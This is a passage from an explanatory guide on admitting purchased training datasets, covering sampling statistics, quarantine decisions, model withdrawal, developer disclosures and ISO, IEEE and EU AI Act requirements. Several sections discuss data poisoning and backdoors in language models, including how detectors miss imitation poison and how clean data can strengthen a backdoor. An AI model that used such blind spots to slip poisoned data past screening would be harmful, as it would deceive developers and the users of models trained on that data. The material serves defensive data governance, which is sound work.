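The accuracy figures by origin are the most informative entry because they show a difference that the overall figure of 3% would have hidden. The pairs without full records are wrong more than twice as often as the rest, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Perhaps the supplier fell behind and hired a subcontractor that kept poor records and did poor work.

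A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% should flag about 50 clean pairs in a set this size. The detectors flagged none, so either their thresholds are much stricter than that rate implies or the programs did not run properly. The reviewers therefore added ten kinds of imitation poison to a copy of the dataset, and the detectors detected four of them.

Let *p* be the chance that the dataset is poisoned before screening, and *m* the chance that the detectors miss the poison. If a clean dataset would raise no alarms, the chance of poison after a silent result is:

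P(poisoned | no alarms) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With *p* at 1% and *m* at 60%, the answer is about 0.6%. The lack of alarms is some evidence that the dataset is clean, but much weaker evidence than the phrase "no alarms" suggests. The result also depends on how closely the imitation poison resembles what a real attacker would use.

### Accept, accept a part, quarantine or reject

| Choice | For | Against |
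|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | The overall error rate passes, and training can start now | The developer would ignore its own origin requirement and train on 10,000 pairs that it can't trace |
| Accept the 40,000 with full records | They have fewer errors, and the developer can remove one writer's work later if necessary | A known writer can still be careless or dishonest |
| Quarantine | The supplier gets time to find the missing records | Training may have to wait, and the supplier may be tempted to invent the records |
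| Reject everything | The developer gets its money back and avoids the risk | It loses 40,000 pairs that meet the requirements |

The developer should probably accept the 40,000 and quarantine the other 10,000 for, say, 30 days. The supplier should provide evidence that dates from when the work was done, such as payment records or submission logs. A spreadsheet filled in afterwards wouldn't be enough. If the evidence doesn't arrive, the developer rejects the 10,000 and claims a refund. Even with the evidence, those pairs still have to pass the accuracy requirement separately, and at 6% they would fail.

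In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples of the same task made a backdoor stronger, so the other 40,000 pairs might help an attacker. Someone on the product team may object that those pairs outnumber the doubtful ones four to one. That is a fair point about ordinary errors, but it may not apply to a backdoor.

Before training, the developer also has to measure the smaller dataset again. If the 10,000 removed pairs included most of the questions in Polish, the remaining 40,000 could fail a language coverage requirement that the full set had met.

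Rejecting the whole dataset becomes the better choice if the supplier promised complete records and hid the gap, because the developer would have little reason to trust the other 40,000 records.

### If the model will give medical advice

In a 3% error rate, a misspelt drug name counts as much as a fatal dose. For a medical assistant, the reviewers would have to sort the 60 errors by severity. If doctors judged three of them dangerous, that would be 0.15% of the sample, or about 75 dangerous answers in the full dataset. With so few cases, the true number could be from about 15 to 220.

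A reasonable requirement might be 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the answers are dangerous. To show that by sampling, doctors would have to check about 3,000 pairs and find no dangerous answers, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes a pair. The dataset has already failed, since the first 2,000 pairs contained three dangerous answers.

For this purpose the developer should reject the 10,000 pairs and quarantine the 40,000. Doctors could then review every pair with medical content, correct the errors and draw a new sample for a second decision. If that costs too much, the developer can buy better data or narrow the project, as ISO allows. If the developer records that the assistant "will not give medical advice", it would also have to test whether the finished model declines to give it, because users may still ask.

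An approval should always state which use the dataset is approved for. Otherwise, another team may find the dataset in a folder marked "approved" and use it for something the reviewers never considered.

### Changes after admission

An approval applies to one version of a dataset. If someone later corrects 200 answers, the new version needs its own approval, but reviewers do not have to recheck the whole dataset. They can compare the two versions, check the 200 changes and confirm that nothing else changed. Japan AISI recommends version control for datasets and a change history that is easy to consult.

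Other changes leave the approved files untouched but alter what the developer knows about them. It helps to agree in advance which events reopen a decision:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes its workforce, subcontractor or the model that writes its data | Treat the next batch as if it came from a new supplier |
| The supplier reports a break-in | Quarantine the batches it held at the time and compare their hashes with earlier records |
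| Someone discovers a new kind of poisoning | Screen the stored data again with a detector that can recognise it |
| A model trained on the data behaves oddly | Stop further use of the data until someone finds the cause |
| A team wants to use the data for another purpose | Make a new decision against new requirements |
| The review date passes | Check whether the facts, licences and requirements are still current |

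An expiry date is useful because it ends a dataset's approval even if nobody has noticed a problem. Without one, a dataset approved in 2024 will probably stay approved until something goes wrong.

### Withdrawing data from trained models

Suppose that in October the supplier admits that one contractor faked the origin records for 2,000 of the 40,000 accepted pairs. Japan AISI's steps for retiring data are to notify users, mark the data clearly, archive them if necessary, erase them so that nobody can restore them, and check that the deletion worked. However, deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them.

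The developer first needs a list of the models trained on that version of the dataset. It also needs to know which later models were trained on those models' output, because traits can pass between models that way. Finding all these models is easy if every training run recorded the hashes of its data, but nearly impossible without those records.

The developer's next step depends on how people use each model. It can delete a research prototype. For an assistant with thousands of users, the developer could return to the previous release while it repeats the fine-tuning without the 2,000 pairs. If a successor is still in training, stopping now costs less than stopping later. The developer should decide beforehand who has the authority to take a model out of service, because that person will be under heavy pressure not to.

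The developer should usually keep one sealed copy of the suspect data until the repair is finished. Investigators need the examples to work out what the model learned from them, and unlearning methods can't run without them. For illegal images, the developer should instead follow the authorities' instructions.

### How admission decisions go wrong

Outsiders rarely see these records, so nobody can say how often the process fails. Three weaknesses are fairly predictable, though.

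A team may set its thresholds after seeing the results. If the limit was 2% and the dataset came back at 3%, someone could suggest that 4% was always the realistic figure. The developer can prevent this by storing a dated hash of the requirements before delivery, so that anyone who wants to change them later has to do so openly and give a reason.

Teams facing deadlines make exceptions to the admission thresholds, and the risks add up even if each exception looks harmless. If each has a 2% chance of admitting a seriously bad dataset, a company that grants 20 a year has about a one in three chance of admitting at least one. Every exception should therefore have an expiry date, a named person who accepts the risk, and the details that *RoboLineage* stores for an override. Managers should also count the exceptions. If nine of the last twelve datasets needed one, either the thresholds are wrong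 or nobody is applying them.

The team that needs the data may also be the one that approves it. Its members know the data best and are probably honest, but a rejection hurts them immediately, while a hidden backdoor may harm someone else a year later. A large company can have a separate group decide. In a company of five, a colleague from another project could decide, or the company could pay an outside reviewer for the riskiest datasets. An independent reviewer who can only advise will not help much, though. ISO/IEC 5259-3 requires organisations to give the people involved the authority they need, which here must include the authority to reject a dataset.

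### What developers disclose about their own checks

Leading developers publish little that would let an outsider judge their decisions about which datasets to admit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores their transparency out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

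EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, found 80 and graded 64. It listed another 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. The table gives some of the grades, from A+ to F.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
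|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz describe the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The method assigns weighted questions to each field of the official form, such as whether a developer lists the specific versions of the private datasets it obtained. The grades therefore measure how clear and informative a summary is about the data, not how good the data are.

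OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is a typical example from a large developer. It appeared in July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl as a source. It also mentions filtering for quality and safety, removing duplicates and reducing personal information. It says measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used all of them.

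The part of OpenAI's summary most relevant to the 50,000 pairs covers private data from third parties. There, OpenAI writes only that the data span "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and that it complies with the law. It adds elsewhere that vendors and experienced professionals created some of the data. The summary doesn't give error rates, acceptance thresholds or the number of rejected datasets, and it doesn't mention poisoning.

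Statements outside the EU form are similar. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* lists steps such as deduplication, quality filtering and content filtering. Apple (2026) discloses that its sources include data "licensed or purchased from third parties". Readers can learn from a list of steps that a company filters its data, but not how well the filters work.

Part of the reason is the form, whose section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content and leaves everything else to an optional box, where OpenAI entered "N/A". Developers also have a good reason to keep exact detector settings secret, since attackers could use them, but a company could safely publish its measured label error, the share of purchased datasets it rejected and the number of exceptions it granted. The developers of Olmo 3 already publish how many documents each of their filters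 removed.

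## Meeting ISO, IEEE and European requirements

Developers write their own requirements for admitting training data. Customers and regulators need requirements they can apply to many developers, so they use published standards and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

### Which documents bind whom

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. For instance, a hospital could refuse to buy a model unless its maker follows ISO/IEC 5259. Some standards also allow certification, in which an outside company audits an organisation and issues a certificate if the organisation meets the requirements.

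The EU also has harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. This means regulators assume that the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, though they can still act on evidence that it doesn't. Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

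The table lists the main documents. Most of the European and ISO/IEC entries follow Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards body published in July. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Scope | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Data and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding on providers |
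| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1 to 5 | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | Published | Voluntary; auditors can check an organisation against part 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Management of AI within an organisation | Published | Voluntary; certification available |
| IEEE 2801-2022 | Datasets for medical AI | Active recommended practice | Voluntary guidance |
| IEEE P4141 | Data for generative models | Project authorised in June 2026 | None yet |
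| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for the AI Act | Published, not harmonised | Intended to support Article 17 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development | Intended to support Article 10 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Intended to support Article 15(5) |

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series in Europe

Part 1 of the series explains its vocabulary, part 2 covers quality characteristics and measures, part 3 management, part 4 processes and part 5 governance. Part 6, on displaying the results of quality measures, was in a ballot in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

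European standards bodies can adopt an international standard without changing it. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 5259 has become EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. CEN, one of the European bodies, consulted on parts 1, 3 and 4 between January and April 2025. Lithuania's consultation page for part 3, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists zero comments.

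Once CEN adopts a standard, its members in 34 countries have to make it a national standard. This helps companies that want to use the same wording across borders, but it doesn't make the standard harmonised. A developer who follows part 3 therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures with which it directs its work on AI. An annex lists controls that the organisation can apply, five of them on data:

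| Control | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| A.7.2, data for development | Sets up and follows processes for managing data |
| A.7.3, acquisition | Documents how it acquires and selects data |
| A.7.4, quality | Defines quality requirements and makes sure the data meet them |
| A.7.5, provenance | Defines a process for recording provenance |
| A.7.6, preparation | Documents its criteria for choosing preparation methods |

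The organisation may leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. A certificate on a supplier's website therefore doesn't show whether the supplier applies all five controls, so a buyer should ask for the statement. The buyer should also ask which parts of the organisation the certificate covers, since these may not include the department that produces the data.

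A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. The certificate applies to the management system, so it does not guarantee the quality of any particular dataset.

European standards bodies are considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't intend it to become a harmonised standard for the AI Act. EN 18286 is the candidate for that, and it covers the law's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. An annex in the draft of EN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the ISO/IEC standard can reuse much of its paperwork (CEN's *Artificial intelligence*).

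### IEEE's medical standard and its new project

The professional association IEEE covers medical data in its *Recommended Practice for the Quality Management of Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), numbered 2801-2022. It describes the records an organisation should keep, from collection and annotation through to storage, updates and retirement, along with responsibilities, resources and quality control. Because it is a recommended practice, most of it is advice. The hospital group from the skin-lesion example could use it to decide which records to keep, but would still have to choose its own thresholds.

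IEEE authorised project P4141 on 4 June 2026. The planned standard, *Standard for Data Quality Assessment and Labeling Consistency for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is meant to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. Its scope includes quality metrics for tokens, procedures for removing duplicates, benchmarks for agreement between annotators, and a format for data quality certificates.

Benchmarks for annotator agreement could be more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but a single pass mark would be hard to apply across datasets because measures such as Cohen's kappa vary with the mix of labels. P4141's scope doesn't mention poisoning or provenance. The standard doesn't exist yet, so no supplier can truthfully advertise "P4141 compliance".

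### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A general writing assistant would normally fall outside Article 10, but developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content.

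James Davenport, who leads the European working group on data standards, sets out most of the article in a presentation (Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. They have to cover eight subjects:

- design choices
- how the provider collected the data and where they came from
- preparation, such as annotation and cleaning
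- assumptions about what the data measure
- whether enough suitable data are available
- possible biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination
- measures against those biases
- gaps in the data and how to deal with them

Under paragraph 3, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Each part of that phrase has a different strength:

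**Relevance** has no qualifier. If dermatoscope pictures are no use for a model that works on phone photographs, the provider can't excuse using them by pointing to its effort.

**Representativeness** must be "sufficient" for the intended purpose. Paragraph 3 also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and paragraph 4 adds that the data must take into account the geographical and other features of the setting. A set of skin images that is sufficient in one region may therefore not be in another.

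Datasets must be **free of errors and complete** "to the best extent possible". An absolute rule would have been unworkable, since Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in all ten of the well-known datasets they examined. But the article gives no acceptable error rate, and it is unclear how much a provider has to spend. For example, having three dermatologists check every label in a dataset of 10,000 photographs would be possible but expensive. A provider who chose a cheaper check should at least record why it was enough.

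Providers may meet these requirements with a combination of datasets. That suits the hospital's plan to train on a set enriched with melanomas and test on others. If a system involves no training, the requirements apply only to its test data.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

A provider can't check whether a dataset represents different ethnic groups without information about ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. Article 10(5) lets providers process such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

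Deleting the data makes later audits harder. A provider can keep the totals for each group and a record of why it needed the data, but an auditor may not be able to repeat the original calculation.

Davenport says the working group isn't standardising this paragraph, partly because it is a permission, not a requirement. The group also lacks the expertise to define phrases such as "strictly necessary". The 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the permission beyond high-risk systems but doesn't require anyone to look for bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

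### The duty on poisoning in Article 15

Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning. Clarke and colleagues used real bird names that were on topic, so a reviewer who checked only for errors and relevance could have approved them.

Article 15(5) fills that gap by requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components, including poisoned checkpoints that a developer downloads.

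The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not clearly cover an annotator who poisons data while doing paid work, because the annotator has permission to edit the files. A sensible provider would treat that permission as limited to honest work and include annotators among its possible attackers.

The draft standard for this duty is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity specifications for artificial intelligence. It has separate sections on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into the five tasks in the law. Other sections cover tests of resistance to poisoning and criteria for accepting the results. The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than usual, including tampering with documents that a model looks up while answering.

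The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", following an older security standard. A contract that promises "data integrity" should therefore specify whether that means correct data, unchanged data or both.

Providers may use other measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the choice in their technical documentation. The draft also warns that it doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, which is realistic because detectors often miss poisoned data they weren't designed to find.

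Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is already available. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and lists data poisoning among the risks, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Developers could start with it while they wait for prEN 18282.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. The EU therefore postponed the duties with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

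| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as a program that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The skin-lesion model would probably fall under the later date, as medical software.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without ever applying Article 10 to its data. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

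The amendment also requires the Commission to ask for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. A maker of medical devices could then follow one set of standards instead of two.

### prEN 18284, the draft standard for datasets

prEN 18284 is the draft that matters most for Article 10. Its planned content includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*.

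The June 2025 version, which Davenport outlines, had separate clauses for raw data and annotations. Clause 7.10 covered poisoned data, clause 8.11 covered poisoned annotations, and both referred readers to the cybersecurity standard. This separation is useful because different people can tamper with each. For example, someone who posts comments on websites can poison the raw text but not a dermatologist's labels. Later clauses covered the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets, and the need for test data to be independent of training data.

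Because of the cross-references, a provider who buys only the dataset standard may find little in it about detecting poisoned data. The provider's data team and security team will also have to agree on who screens the data, or each may assume the other has done it.

The working group reviewed the draft in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before any public consultation. Luxembourg's list still showed it as under development in July. The remaining steps are a consultation, a formal vote, publication and citation in the Official Journal.

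EN 18286 gives an idea of how long that might take. CEN sent it out for consultation in October 2025. It drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough support in the first vote. The final vote closed in June 2026, more than seven months after the consultation began. If prEN 18284 entered consultation in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, its final vote would close around the end of August, leaving about three months for publication, the Commission's review and citation before the first duties start. Providers should therefore begin measuring their data before the final text is available.

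### From the law to a file of evidence

The skin-lesion model illustrates how a provider might turn the legal duty on representativeness into evidence. The figures are again fictional.

| Step | For the skin-lesion test set |
|---|---|
| Law | Article 10(3): the data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists representativeness as a quality characteristic; prEN 18284 is due to define metrics for it |
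| Requirement | Skin-tone shares in the test set must be close to those among the region's patients |
| Measure | Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 |
| Result | 810 of 3,000 images, or 27%, show darker skin, compared with 30% of patients; the divergence is 0.002, so the set passes |
| Evidence | The source of the 30% figure, the labelling instructions, the counts, the program and its output, the root of the test set's hash tree, and the name of the person who approved the result |

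CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published a technical report that helps with the second step. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) links Articles 10 and 15 to the characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 and other standards. It gives an overview and sets no thresholds.

The hospital therefore chose the limit of 0.01 itself, and the file has to explain why. An auditor who disagrees can then see what the hospital decided and challenge it.

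The 30% figure must be checked with the same care. If it came from an old survey and the real share is 40%, the divergence rises to about 0.037 and the test set fails. A correct calculation and a matching hash wouldn't reveal the error, because both depend on a population figure that someone else supplied.

A pass is also weak evidence about the cases that matter most medically. At the rates in the earlier example, the 3,000 images would include only three melanomas on darker skin, so the file needs the results from the separate test set for that group too.

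### The case for flexible thresholds

Under most of these standards, organisations set requirements, measure the data and keep records, but choose their own numerical thresholds. ISO/IEC 5259-3, for example, has to suit organisations of any type or size, as the certification company SGS points out.

There are good reasons for this. A rule that 99% of labels must match a biopsy makes sense for melanomas but not for web pages. Toxic text might help one developer but be a poor choice for another who publishes the model's weights. Methods also change quickly, and a standard that required a particular detector for poisoned data could force companies to keep using it after attackers had learned to avoid it.

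China's sampling rules for generative AI, by contrast, set fixed numbers, so a regulator can repeat a provider's check. But that check covers compliance with content rules, not overall quality.

Because organisations can choose their own thresholds, two suppliers can both follow ISO/IEC 5259-3 while one accepts 1% wrong answers and the other 10%. A buyer who knows only that both conform can't tell them apart. A reasonable compromise would be to keep this flexibility but require organisations to publish their thresholds and results with any claim of conformity. The certificate format planned for P4141 could include both, if its working group decides to do so.

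### A conforming process can admit poisoned data

Suppose a company buys a set of maths examples, some of them poisoned like those in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment. The company has a complete provenance record, written requirements and trained reviewers. The reviewers find few wrong answers, a recognised detector then gives no useful warning, and a manager approves the dataset.

An auditor who examined this decision could find that everyone had followed the procedure. The company would conform even though the model would still learn from the poisoned data. Furukawa and Oprea's detectors missed most of the poison, so this could easily happen to a careful company.

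Auditors also check only a sample of records. If a company makes 400 admission decisions a year and the auditor examines 20 at random, each decision has a 5% chance of being examined. Even for those 20, the auditor would read the record, not screen the data again.

Conformity helps after an attack, because a company with good records can trace the poisoned data and the models trained on them. The poisoning tests planned in prEN 18282 could also help before one, especially if providers have to add imitation poison to their data and report how much their detectors miss. Auditors could then judge how well the detectors work as well as whether the provider followed a procedure.

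### Who can read the standards

Companies have to buy most of these documents. Germany's standards body charges at least €149.80 even for the draft of prEN 18282 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). That is a small expense for a company that trains models, but a patient who wants to know what "sufficiently representative" means in practice would also have to pay, perhaps for several standards that refer to one another.

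In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman noted in a letter to the Commission that the ruling doesn't settle access to drafts or committee papers (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The ruling also doesn't cover ISO/IEC 5259 or other standards that aren't harmonised. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, has called for easier public access (EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*).

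### Who writes them

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that "a few large companies" dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish who employed the experts involved, but the Commission said it had no documents showing this. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether the complaint is true.

Trade unions object to the cost of taking part in standardisation. According to slides from an event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the unions think only "professional" standardisers can afford it. National bodies hold the votes, and the unions don't have an expert for each of the 34 members. They can submit a formal opinion, but the slides describe that right as having "limited teeth".

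The Commission does have some control. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work without a vote, and it plans to have its own experts review each finished standard. It also agreed to assess the drafts before public consultation, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

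A shortage of experts may matter as much as who employs them. The Commission blamed the shortage for much of the delay, and Davenport's presentation ends with an appeal for suggestions and papers on dataset governance. With so few experts, any company that can spare an engineer for several years gains influence, even if it didn't intend to. That company may also prefer standards that leave the thresholds to its own judgment.

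### Do certified organisations have better data?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of training data from certified and uncertified organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023, and most of the 5259 series from 2024. Companies also rarely let outsiders measure their datasets.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Researchers would need to measure the same companies before and after certification, alongside similar companies that never applied. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% label error rate from a 4% one, they would have to check about 5,300 labels in each group, and more if errors cluster within particular companies.

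Certification could improve data by making organisations investigate the causes of errors. It could also take reviewers away from the data to fill in forms. Until someone measures the effect, a buyer should treat a certificate as a reason to expect good records, but still inspect the data.
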